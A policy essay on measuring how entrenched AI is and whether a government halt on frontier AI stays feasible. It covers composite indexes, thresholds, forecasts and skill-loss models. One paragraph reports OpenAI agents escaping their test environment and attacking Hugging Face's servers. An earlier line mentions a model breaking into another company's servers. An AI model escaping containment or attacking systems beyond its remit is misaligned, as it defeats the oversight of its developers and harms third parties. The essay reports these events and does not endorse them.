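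*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs doubts that the essay marks a change of policy, since some readers may take it as only the journal's view. The essay's proposals are also much milder than its warning. It does not call for a slowdown, opposes export controls, and supports giving industry room to innovate and starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief.

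In an earlier commentary on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, 钟 (2026) called loss of control a real risk after an OpenAI model had broken into another company's servers. 钟 blamed weak American regulation and insisted, more bluntly, that the answer was never to refuse to develop or use AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Chinese developers may need to advance faster, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

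In early November China's planning agency announced work on AI legislation and on safety standards covering AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for them. Such standards could give China inspectors and rules that a halt would need, but they could just as well make the public more comfortable with rapid growth.

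Contacts with Washington have gone a little further. In September the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the US Treasury secretary said that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. Keeping humans involved would limit how armed forces use AI, but both countries could do that while training ever more capable models.

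## Can the measures be combined into one index?

A composite index would combine investment, adoption, critical services and the other measures into one number. It is easy to compute, but the result depends heavily on choices that can't be made from the data alone. For example, if investment scored 80 out of 100 for entrenchment, adoption 40 and critical services 10, common methods of combining the three scores would give results ranging from 32 to 80.

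The standard guide to building such an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD prepared with the European Commission's research center. The method is to define the concept, choose indicators, fill gaps in the data, put the indicators on one scale, weight them, combine them and test the result.

### Defining the concept and choosing indicators

The OECD advises people building an index to decide what they want to measure before they look at the available data. Here, that is entrenchment, the sum of the ties that make a halt difficult to adopt. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) divides a similar idea into finance, infrastructure, capability, productivity expectations, governance and effects on society, but does not propose a score. The index builder also has to choose a kind of halt, because a training ban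 would mainly hurt investors, while a shutdown would also hurt users.

The eight indicators below are public and fairly regular, though none of them directly measures what anyone would lose. The delays are approximate.

| Indicator | Public source | Frequency | Delay | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | Company accounts | Quarterly | A month | Includes spending unrelated to AI |
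| US spending on data centers and computers | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Quarterly | A month, then revisions | Includes ordinary office computers |
| AI companies' share of the stock market | Share prices | Daily | None | No agreed list of AI companies |
| Share of US businesses using AI | Census Bureau | Every two weeks | A few weeks | Counts light and heavy use alike |
| Highly material AI systems in British finance | Bank of England survey | Every two years | Several months | Covers one sector and relies on firms' own ratings |
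| AI use cases in US civilian agencies | Federal inventory | Yearly | Several months | Gives a small tool the same weight as a vital one |
| US military request for autonomy | Pentagon budget | Yearly | None, as it covers the coming year | Mostly drones, and Congress may refuse it |
| AI companies' lobbying | Disclosure reports | Quarterly | Three weeks | Also rises when a halt becomes more likely |

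The stock market figure depends on what counts as an AI company. Axios describes roughly 40% of the market as tied to the "AI narrative" and says that a third of US wealth depends on those shares. An analyst could reasonably include or exclude a utility that sells power to data centers.

The indicators are also updated at different intervals. A quarterly index would reuse each Bank of England figure for about eight quarters, while share prices change daily. Most of the index's short-term movement would therefore come from share prices. The sell-off of autumn 2026 could have made the window seem to be opening while companies were still building data centers.

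Some of the indicators overlap. Hyperscaler capex pays for much of the American data center spending, and expectations about both affect AI share prices. If all three scored 80, adoption scored 40 and critical services scored 10, the average of the five would be 58. Including only one of the three overlapping indicators would lower the average to 43. The OECD warns about this kind of double counting but doesn't recommend dropping every indicator that closely tracks another. In one European index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website arguably described different things, even though their correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match.

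### Filling the gaps

Data are scarcest for critical services, which matter most in a shutdown. Leaving critical services out of the example would raise the average from 43 to 60. Filling the gap with the average of the other two scores would also give 60, but the index would then look complete.

Such estimates are safest when data are missing by chance. The OECD gives an example of data that are not missing by chance, a survey in which households with high incomes are less likely to report their income. Likewise, operators with no fallback and armed forces with secret contracts are among the least likely to report, so the missing values may be higher than the published ones.

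Another solution is to measure something easier to count. The Digital Sovereignty Index, which covers about 50 countries, counts servers instead of users, so a server with five users counts as much as one with 50,000. It does this because information on user numbers is "almost certainly out of reach", one of the people behind it told Resilience Media (2026).

### Choosing a scale

Dollars and percentages have no meaningful average, so builders first convert every indicator to the same scale. One common method sets a lower and an upper limit for each:

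score = 100 × (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The choice of limits can create a dramatic trend. The Census Bureau's adoption rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The score rises from 17 to 25 with limits of 0% and 100%, but from 23 to 96 with limits of 15% and 25%, as if the window had almost closed within a year.

A scale can also hide a trend. Suppose a country's adoption rate rises from 20% to 25% in a year while the leading country's rises from 40% to 50%. An index that divides each country's rate by the leader's gives the first country a score of 50 out of 100 in both years, even though adoption rose in both countries. Such an index is reasonable for ranking countries but not for tracking how quickly the window is closing.

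Some builders take the limits from the lowest and highest values on record. An indicator that rises every year then scores 100 every year, and the builder has to recalculate all the earlier scores each time. The unit of measurement can also affect the result. In an OECD example that combines temperature and humidity, one country's index rises very slightly between two years if temperature is in Celsius but falls very slightly if it is in Fahrenheit.

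*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes an index of AI capability, recommends publishing the limits and keeping them fixed for a set period. This makes scores comparable over time but doesn't make the limits correct. An investment score of 100 should mean that investors could block a halt, and nobody knows how much investment that would take.

### Weighting the scores

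The simplest index is a weighted average:

index = *w*₁ × investment + *w*₂ × adoption + *w*₃ × critical services

The weights add up to 1. If three measures score 80, 40 and 10, equal weights give an index of (80 + 40 + 10) / 3 = 43. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 16 + 12 + 5 = 33.

The weights in an average determine how much of a change in one measure offsets a change in another, although people usually think of them as showing importance. With weights of 0.2 for investment and 0.5 for critical services, a 25-point fall in investment cancels a 10-point rise in critical services. Anyone who chooses these weights is claiming that the two changes would have equal and opposite effects on the difficulty of a halt.

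Statistical methods can derive weights from how the indicators move together, but those correlations don't show which groups could block a halt. The index's builders can instead ask experts to divide 100 points among the indicators. The OECD considers this workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, but warns that experts may give points to whatever they think needs urgent action. An AI executive and a campaigner for a halt would probably divide the points differently.

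Differences in weighting can change the results a great deal. The OECD tried five weighting methods on a United Nations index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland came first every time, but Norway ranked anywhere from 5th to 16th.

Using different weights for each kind of halt makes sense but can produce an absurd result. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 might suit a shutdown, because they give critical services the most weight. For a training ban, someone might choose 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The shutdown would then score 33 and the training ban 65, so the index would rate the ban as almost twice as hard. But a shutdown includes a training ban, so it would anger the same investors and many other people. The error arises because the weights must add up to 1, so giving more weight to hospitals means giving less to investors. Adding up the opposition from each group, without averaging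 it, would avoid the problem.

### Combining the scores

An average lets low dependence in one area offset high dependence in another. In an OECD example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although conditions in the two countries are very different.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and then takes a root, which penalizes uneven results. It gives the OECD's first country 2.1 and the second 6. In the AI example it gives

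(80 × 40 × 10)^(1/3) ≈ 32

This rule assumes that every part is necessary, because a single zero makes the whole index zero. That assumption may suit an index of capability, if an AI system that lacks one essential ability is of little use. It doesn't suit an index of entrenchment, which would be zero if no critical service used AI, even if AI investment reached a tenth of GDP and investors could block any halt.

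If any one group can block a halt, the index should be the highest score, which is 80 here, because investors can block a halt just as easily even if hospitals could manage without AI. But this only works if a score of 80 means the same blocking power in every area. It also ignores changes in the lower scores, so the score for critical services could rise from 10 to 75 without affecting the index.

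Measurement errors also push the maximum upward. Suppose six indicators should all score 50, but each has an independent and equal chance of coming out 10 points too high or too low. The maximum will be 60 unless all six are too low, which has a 1 in 64 chance of happening.

Few groups have a veto. AI investors, for example, must persuade legislators, who may weigh their complaints alongside those of users and generals. In that case the groups' influence adds up, and a sum or an average describes it better than the maximum.

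Adding or averaging indicators assumes that the effect of each one doesn't depend on the others. The OECD cites experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together did much more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects. AI may be similar, since Barnett expects societal dependence and company influence to make each other's effects worse. A simple sum would then understate entrenchment when both were high.

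### Testing the result

The OECD recommends testing an index by recalculating it with other reasonable choices and publishing the range of results. Suppose a market fall lowers the investment score from 80 to 70 in the second year, while the adoption score rises from 40 to 45 and the critical services score from 10 to 25.

| Rule | First year | Second year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 43 | 47 | A point counts the same in every area |
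| Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 33 | 40 | A point in critical services is worth 2.5 in investment |
| Geometric mean | 32 | 43 | Every area is necessary |
| Maximum | 80 | 70 | The strongest group can block a halt alone |

The window is closing under the first three rules and opening under the maximum. The choice of data matters about as much as the choice of rule. Furman's gross figure for US investment scores 83 and his above-trend figure scores 43 when the limits are set at 0% and 3% of GDP.

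A test like this can show that a result is fragile, but not that it is right. To check whether an index is right, the OECD suggests comparing it with an outcome it should be linked to. For example, an index of conditions for start-ups should be higher where more new firms open. No government has yet halted frontier AI, so there is no such outcome to compare with an index of entrenchment.

### Indexes that already exist

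Climate researchers have faced a similar problem with carbon lock-in, the tendency of polluting technologies to persist once they are in place. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) compares the International Energy Agency's business-as-usual scenario with one that limits warming to 2°C. It measures how long equipment lasts, how much extra carbon dioxide new equipment would emit over its lifetime, what carbon price would make early replacement worthwhile, and how far a technology's market share differs between the two scenarios. It shows all four measures on one chart without merging them.

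An average would have hidden some of their most useful results. Coal plants last about 45 years, but a carbon price of about $30 a tonne would be enough to replace them early. Passenger cars wear out much sooner, but replacing them early would require a price of more than $1,000 a tonne, so buying efficient cars in the first place would be cheaper.

The comparison of two scenarios would also work for AI. If companies plan to build $100 billion of data centers, and only $60 billion would be worth building under a training ban, the ban would threaten the other $40 billion. The answer would depend heavily on the scenarios, as Erickson and colleagues say of their own results. They also suggest measuring political lock-in by campaign contributions or by the number of voting-age people a technology employs. The eight indicators above don't include jobs, which would be worth adding.

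Carbon lock-in became an influential idea before these measures existed. According to *Unlocking lock in and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2022), the idea dates from the early 2000s, and think tanks, academics and campaigners adopted it widely. There was later enough research on lock-in from long-lived capital for Fisch-Romito, Guivarch and colleagues (2020) to publish a systematic map of it.

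Most AI indexes rank countries by readiness or achievement. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is a simple average of scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks. The IMF put it online in June 2024, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research Tool* (2024). The BIS, a bank for central banks, used the 2023 values for 174 countries in an analysis that cites research from 2026. A delay of that length may not matter for a ranking, but it would matter when measuring a window that could close within a few years. Preparedness also differs from dependence on AI, since a skilled workforce raises a country's score but could also help the country manage without AI.

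Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by research, investment and other AI activity, and lets users change the weights. This shows that the weights are a matter of judgment, but it also lets users adjust them until a country they favor ranks well. The *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) has a different problem. Until its eighth edition, it focused on how ready governments were to use AI in public services. Its publishers then changed the central question, so a country's score could change even if nothing in the country had.

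Other projects have set useful standards. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which measures whether countries have AI rules and safeguards but not whether they work, had an independent statistical audit. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which scores how ready industries are to gain from AI, requires that any analyst with the same data get within half a point of the same score. An index of entrenchment should meet both standards, though a reproducible score may still fail to measure entrenchment.

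No published index appears to measure what an economy would lose without AI. The closest is the Digital Dependence Index from CASSIS, a research center at the University of Bonn. CASSIS's *Measurement of Digital Dependence* describes the first version, which combines 23 indicators into a score from 0 to 1. CASSIS's *Digital Dependence Index 2.0* announced a second version, due in autumn 2026, that compares 51 countries on hardware, software, platforms and intellectual property.

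That index measures dependence on foreign suppliers. The United States could score low even if its economy couldn't run without AI, because most of the suppliers are American. The data also need careful handling. AlphaGalileo's *Pinpointing Europe’s Digital Dependencies* reports that Europe's surplus in digital trade becomes a deficit once researchers correct for American technology companies based in Ireland.

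The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, counts government-backed projects meant to make countries more self-reliant in AI. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. But CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) leaves out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a halt. A country that builds its own models may also depend more on AI, even as it depends less on other countries.

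Researchers have proposed a measure for single tasks as well. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) defines a dependency ratio:

dependency ratio = quality of the AI's work alone / quality of the person's and AI's joint work

If the AI alone scores 80 and the person and AI together score 100, the ratio of the first score to the second is 0.8. It stays at 0.8 whether the person alone would score 90 or 20, but losing the AI would lower the score by 10 points in the first case and 80 in the second. A measure of dependence on AI therefore has to include what people can do without it.

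### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that people would notice it and find it harder to pick the evidence that suits them. With eight separate indicators, a campaigner can quote one that rose while a lobbyist quotes one that fell. An index with rules fixed in advance would count both. Its builders would also have to publish their weights, whereas someone who concludes from eight charts that the window is closing has weighted them without saying how.

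A composite index can work. GDP, for example, combines haircuts and steel by using their prices as weights. An index of entrenchment could do something similar if economists estimated, in dollars, what each group would lose in a halt. Those losses could be added without inventing weights, but the total would measure economic cost better than it would measure political resistance, which also depends on how concentrated the losses are.

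Until such estimates exist, the objection to an index is the "arbitrary nature of the weighting process", as critics quoted by the OECD put it. Readers don't need an index to see that all the indicators are rising, and when some rise while others fall, the direction of the index may depend on weights that nobody can justify. The OECD, which publishes composite indexes itself, admits that users often misinterpret them.

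Separate indicators also help a government decide what to do, which a combined score of 43 does not. If investors are the main obstacle to a halt, the government could consider buying them out of some contracts. If hospitals have no fallback, it could pay for drills and allow temporary exemptions.

An index that influenced policy would also give companies a reason to manipulate it. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an AI supplier meets the visible standard its customers require and then does too little to prevent the actual harm. Similarly, a company that wanted a halt to look hopeless could announce huge data center plans and quietly shelve them. It could also do this if the indicators were reported separately, but a jump in announced plans would then look suspicious beside flat construction spending.

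For now, it is better to report the indicators separately, in one short list for each kind of halt. The list for a training ban would start with investment that makes sense only if models keep improving. The list for a shutdown would include the same investment, followed by how much work critical services could do without AI. Anyone who wanted an index could calculate it from the published figures, and others could check whether a different rule for combining them reversed the trend.

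## Can any measure mark the point at which a halt becomes infeasible?

Nobody can estimate a threshold, meaning a value of an indicator beyond which a halt to frontier AI is infeasible, because no government has tried a halt. An estimate would require data from actual attempts, just as an engineer has to break some beams to learn what weight breaks one.

Let *E* be the level of entrenchment when a government tries to impose a restriction, and *T* the threshold for that kind of restriction. Then

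success shows that *T* > *E*

failure shows that *T* ≤ *E*

If governments had succeeded in imposing a halt at 20, 30 and 40 on some scale, the record would fit a threshold of 41 and one of 400 equally well. Only a failed attempt could set an upper limit on the threshold. A short run of successes is also weak evidence about the next attempt, because even if each attempt had a 63% chance of failing, three in a row would all succeed about 5% of the time.

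Governments also tend to attempt what they expect to achieve. The lack of an attempt doesn't show whether a halt was feasible, because legislators may have thought it hopeless, thought it unnecessary or never considered it.

The 2026 cases all involve restrictions milder than a halt. In the June suspension, the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for less than three weeks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a second case from the same month, in which OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request. That request rested only on voluntary agreements. The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that a military can change suppliers. None of these restrictions stopped anyone from training a model, so the level of entrenchment at which a training ban becomes infeasible is still unknown, and we may already have passed it.

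Failures are just as hard to interpret. Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills in September, but neither would have imposed a halt, and a new Congress takes office in January. The threshold also moves, since the lockdowns of 2020 suggest that people accept a much larger loss when they are frightened. Estimating it would require failed attempts at several levels of public fear, and attempted halts will probably never be common enough to provide them.

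### Acting before the evidence arrives

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous research by itself. Nor does anyone know, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may therefore discover a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett concludes from this kind of ignorance that they should act early.

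The best argument for this position is that the early steps impose little burden. Barnett wants governments to find existing stocks of chips, build location tracking into new ones, steer small buyers toward renting computing over the internet, and make developers report what their models can do. None of this stops anyone from training a model. Suppose the harm from losing the option to halt would be 100 times the burden of these preparations. They are then worthwhile if they reduce the chance of losing the option by more than one percentage point.

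Halting would cost far more than preparing to halt. If it cost 50 units, the same reasoning would require a reduction of more than 50 points. Not knowing where the threshold lies is therefore a much better argument for preparing to halt than for halting now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty behind Barnett's plan, nevertheless uses this uncertainty to justify limits now, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so waiting risks overshooting. That conclusion depends on how bad overshooting would be, which no measure of entrenchment can show.

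Barnett's argument also supports early action in any year, whether 2023 or 2030, so a government can't use it to judge whether it is early or late. But Barnett doesn't dismiss indicators altogether. The evidence that the window is closing at all consists of trends, such as chip smuggling, the growing number of AI chips in smaller countries, and published research on training across scattered sites.

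### Warning levels

A second view is that governments should agree on warning levels even if nobody can say where the real threshold is, because a level fixed in advance forces a decision. In the United States, the Nunn–McCurdy Act sets such levels for the cost of major weapons. The Pentagon must notify Congress when a weapon's unit cost rises 15% above its current baseline. At 25%, the program is presumed to end unless the defense secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. The 25% level forces officials to defend rising costs, even though nobody believes a weapon becomes unaffordable at exactly that point.

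A decision forced by the same law may change little. In 2024 the estimated cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile program rose to about $141 billion, 81% above its baseline. The Pentagon reviewed the program, certified it and continued it.

AI researchers have mostly proposed warning levels for how dangerous a model is. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky describes pausing until developers know how to go a little further at negligible risk of catastrophe, then pausing again before they go beyond that. This cycle could continue for decades. It would also require a science of AI good enough to detect early signs of danger, which Barnett says does not yet exist.

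Companies have made looser promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company's commitment to "pause development when necessary" because it doesn't define what would trigger a pause. Without a trigger, the company can decide each time that a pause isn't necessary yet.

A warning level for entrenchment would call for a decision about preparations rather than a halt. For example, Congress could require a public review of whether to pay for drills and backup systems, while they were still cheap, once more than a tenth of hospitals had no tested way to work without frontier AI. The one-tenth threshold would be arbitrary, but a government that acted on it too soon would lose only the cost of some drills. Warning levels therefore suit preparations better than they suit a halt, where a false alarm would be very expensive.

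### When political windows reopen

A third view is that political feasibility can rise as well as fall, so there may be no point after which a halt stays infeasible. Dickens hopes that anger over lost jobs will make a pause easier. Several readers who replied to Katja Grace thought an alarming incident could have the same effect. One reader took the June suspension as evidence that the US government could stop most development at the major American companies by ordering it, and settle the details later. Another expected a proper international pause to take years, because governments would have to win support, design the rules, negotiate, fail and negotiate again. These two predictions are compatible, since the first is about an emergency stop in one country and the second is about an international agreement that could last.

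Leicht, who opposes a pause, accepts in *Press Play To Continue* that one is possible, because AI depends on a complex supply chain ending in huge data centers that a government could shut down, though with downsides. Leicht also warns that a failed campaign for a pause would make AI politics worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes demands for regulation from the left and the right, and calls both today's near-absence of federal rules and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. If that is correct, public anger is more likely to bring moderate regulation than a halt.

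*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on how the United States might come to slow AI down, explains why a disaster might not lead to a slowdown. People would argue about what the disaster meant, and the side with the most persuasive account in the first days and weeks would have an advantage. Support for restraint would grow if the public blamed the AI itself, but if it blamed terrorists, China or careless installation, politicians might conclude that the country needed better AI to defend itself. A coalition angry about jobs might also oppose companies' use of AI but not the training of new models.

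In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later investigations found that about 700 agents had taken part. Perez reports that within days of the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed resident evaluators and shared checkpoints, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed the idea the same day. Some of this might have happened anyway. No halt followed, but nobody had been killed, so the episode is weak evidence of what governments would do after a deadly accident.

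### A sharp threshold or a gradual rise

The political feasibility of a halt shifts with every election and scandal, so it makes more sense to ask how likely a halt is to become feasible during some period. Feasibility can look all-or-nothing on any given day because a bill either has enough votes or it doesn't.

Suppose a halt becomes possible only after a shock big enough to overcome the opposition. When entrenchment is low, a moderate shock is enough, and one comes along in 20% of years. When entrenchment is high, only a severe shock will do, and the chance is 5% a year. The chance of at least one opening in five years is

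low entrenchment: 1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%

high entrenchment: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Rising entrenchment makes an opening less likely but never quite rules it out. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise describe how dependence on AI could build up without any single decisive incident. They also compare AI's capabilities with society's ability to control them, but point out that neither has an agreed scale and that the gap between the two provides no universal threshold.

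There is one mathematical argument for a sharp threshold, and it concerns skills. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to people who hand more and more of their work to AI. The model assumes that people need some existing skill in order to learn, that they also need practice, and that they forget what they don't use. Human capability *H* and the share of work delegated to AI, *D*, both run from 0 to 1, and capability changes at the rate

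d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term is learning, which shrinks as people delegate more, and the second is forgetting, which grows. A small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start again. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own and when others are delegating too.

Delegating to AI can create a runaway feedback loop. People who delegate lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more. In simulations with 100 people, capability collapses over a narrow range of *K*.

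| AI capability *K* | Average human capability *H* |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Park and colleagues put the threshold for *K* at about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. They describe it as a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact. Their data support the idea that skills fade. For example, after 12 weeks of using AI, 19 experienced doctors found 21% fewer precancerous growths when working without it. But one measurement per field isn't enough to distinguish a sudden collapse from a steady decline. In the model's equations, a fully skilled population remains stable for any *K* below 1. The lower threshold appears only when the simulation adds random variation between people.

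The claim that the loss is almost irreversible is weaker still. A shutdown would force people to stop delegating, so *D* would be 0. The forgetting term then disappears, and solving what remains gives the time for capability to climb from 0 to one half:

*t* ≈ 4.6 / α

Park and colleagues put the timescale at roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α, where α is the speed of learning. That is more than twenty times too long, because it assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but learning speeds up as skill returns. After correcting for this, their estimate of α from international school tests, 0.013 a year, implies a recovery time of about 350 years. But schools take children from almost no mathematics to competence in about twelve years, so that estimate can't be right for people who are being taught. With an α of 0.5, recovery would take about nine years, which is still a very long time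 for a hospital to wait.

Measured by exam-style tests, *K* passed 0.85 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and reached 0.96 with a model released in 2025. If the threshold is real, society crossed it more than three years ago. Most firms still report no effect on employment or productivity, but the model allows the collapse to take time, and the tests probably overstate what AI can do in real jobs. A threshold that people can cross without noticing would be little use as a warning. It would also mark only when a shutdown becomes more painful, since the model doesn't include investors, voters or generals.

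### Political and technical closure

Technical closure has better-defined limits, because a training ban stops working once someone can train a dangerous model on chips that inspectors can't find. Suppose such a model needs 100,000 GPUs today, and inspectors can't track clusters of fewer than 100. Developers would have to become 1,000 times more efficient to escape the ban. If the computing they need falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time left is

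years = ln(1,000) / ln(*r*)

The results below use Barnett's range of three-fold to sixty-fold a year. In the bottom row, the extreme case, a single chip would be enough.

| Cluster that would be enough | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GPUs | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 GPU | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

The calculation assumes that chips get no faster and that nobody restricts research. A government that needed two years to set up inspections would have time to spare at the slow rate but would already be too late at the fast one. Even for this limit, which is fairly clear, nobody can predict the date to within several years.

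The spread of chips is easier to follow, provided the indicator is the number of untracked chips and not their share of the world's stock. If that share fell from 2% to 1% while the stock grew from 5 million to 20 million, the number of untracked chips would double, from 100,000 to 200,000. The falling share would look reassuring even though the untracked chips would now be enough for two frontier training runs instead of one.

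More efficient training can also make a halt politically harder well before it makes one impossible to enforce, because inspectors have to enter more companies' buildings as the limit falls.

Whether the political or the technical window closes first depends on what counts as closed. If it means that a halt couldn't pass this year, the political window in the United States is probably closed already, since Congress hasn't passed even a mild federal safety law for frontier models. The technical window still appears to be open, because most AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centers. But the political window can reopen after a disaster or an election, while a more efficient training method can't be withdrawn once it is known. In the worst sequence, the public would come to favor a halt after enforcement had become impossible. The technical figures are more useful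 for judging that risk than another survey of AI adoption.

### More direct measures

Forecasts are a possible alternative to measuring entrenchment, because they estimate the chance of a halt directly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. On October 10, 2026, traders on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The two questions differ, but the gap between the estimates suggests that expectations about pauses can change quickly.

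But both questions are about companies, as is a contract on the betting exchange Kalshi that pays out if any of four developers pauses work on any model for safety reasons. OpenAI's voluntary pause this autumn would apparently have met those terms, although no government had halted anything. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training runs* was closer to the right question. Its deadline was January 1, 2025, and the answer was no.

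Even a perfect forecast of a government halt would not measure feasibility, because

P(halt) = P(government tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

A 2% forecast of a halt could mean that governments have a 2% chance of trying and would certainly succeed, or that they will certainly try and have a 2% chance of succeeding. The window is open in the first case and almost closed in the second. A better market would take bets on whether a training ban would still be in force a year after a government announced it, and cancel them if no government announced one. Its price would still overstate the chance of success for attempts in general, since governments tend to try when conditions favor them.

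Company values can show how much investors expect a restriction to cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a market tracking the company's expected value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. One reason it gives for the recovery is that Anthropic seemed likely to win in court. An appeals court later upheld the main designation, so investors can misjudge how long a restriction will last. A similar fall after a halt bill cleared a committee would show that investors took the bill seriously, but not whether it would pass.

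Surveying legislators would measure support for a halt more directly. An anonymous annual survey could ask members of Congress whether they would vote for a training ban today, whether they would after an accident that killed a thousand people, and whether they would if China agreed to the same ban. Comparing their answers would show which condition mattered most. Nobody appears to publish such a survey. Few legislators might respond, and those who did might misjudge what they would do in a crisis.

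Governments could start measuring the time from order to compliance now. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its models in June, according to a news report cited by Perez, while the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude. The times differ so much because a supplier can easily switch off a service that its users would find hard to replace. Neither shows how long a developer would take to stop a large training run and prove to inspectors that it had stopped. A yearly drill could measure that, though it would test enforcement and not political support.

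Legal readiness can also be measured. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven included a binding requirement that it be possible to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. The survey covers stopping systems already in use, but the same method would work for training. Someone could record each year which countries have an official with the power to halt a training run, what evidence that official needs, and who decides when training may restart. A rising count of such countries would show that a halt was getting easier to carry out, even while investment and the wider use of AI were making it harder to decide on one.

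### Two hazards of publishing a threshold

If a respected institute announced that a halt would become infeasible once AI investment reached 4% of GDP, some supporters would give up the day investment reached that level. Leahy and Gabe, who have discussed pauses with investors, politicians and safety researchers, describe supporters already giving up without any such threshold. Many people told them that stopping would be good but is infeasible, so they argue only for milder policies. Politicians who hear only the milder requests will conclude that hardly anyone wants a halt. The announcement could therefore help make a halt infeasible, even if the 4% figure was a guess.

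Companies would also know how far they had to go to make a halt infeasible. They could inflate the figures, as they could with an index, or increase dependence on AI itself, for example by selling models to hospitals below cost. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand. With a published deadline, they would know when to start.

Both hazards are smaller if reaching the published number triggers a review instead of being treated as proof that a halt is no longer feasible. Supporters of a halt would then have a reason to become more active as the measure neared that number. A company that didn't want inspectors and mandatory drills would have a reason to stay below it, though it might do so by hiding how much its customers depend on AI. Regulators would therefore need to base the measure on something they can check themselves, such as a drill they have watched.
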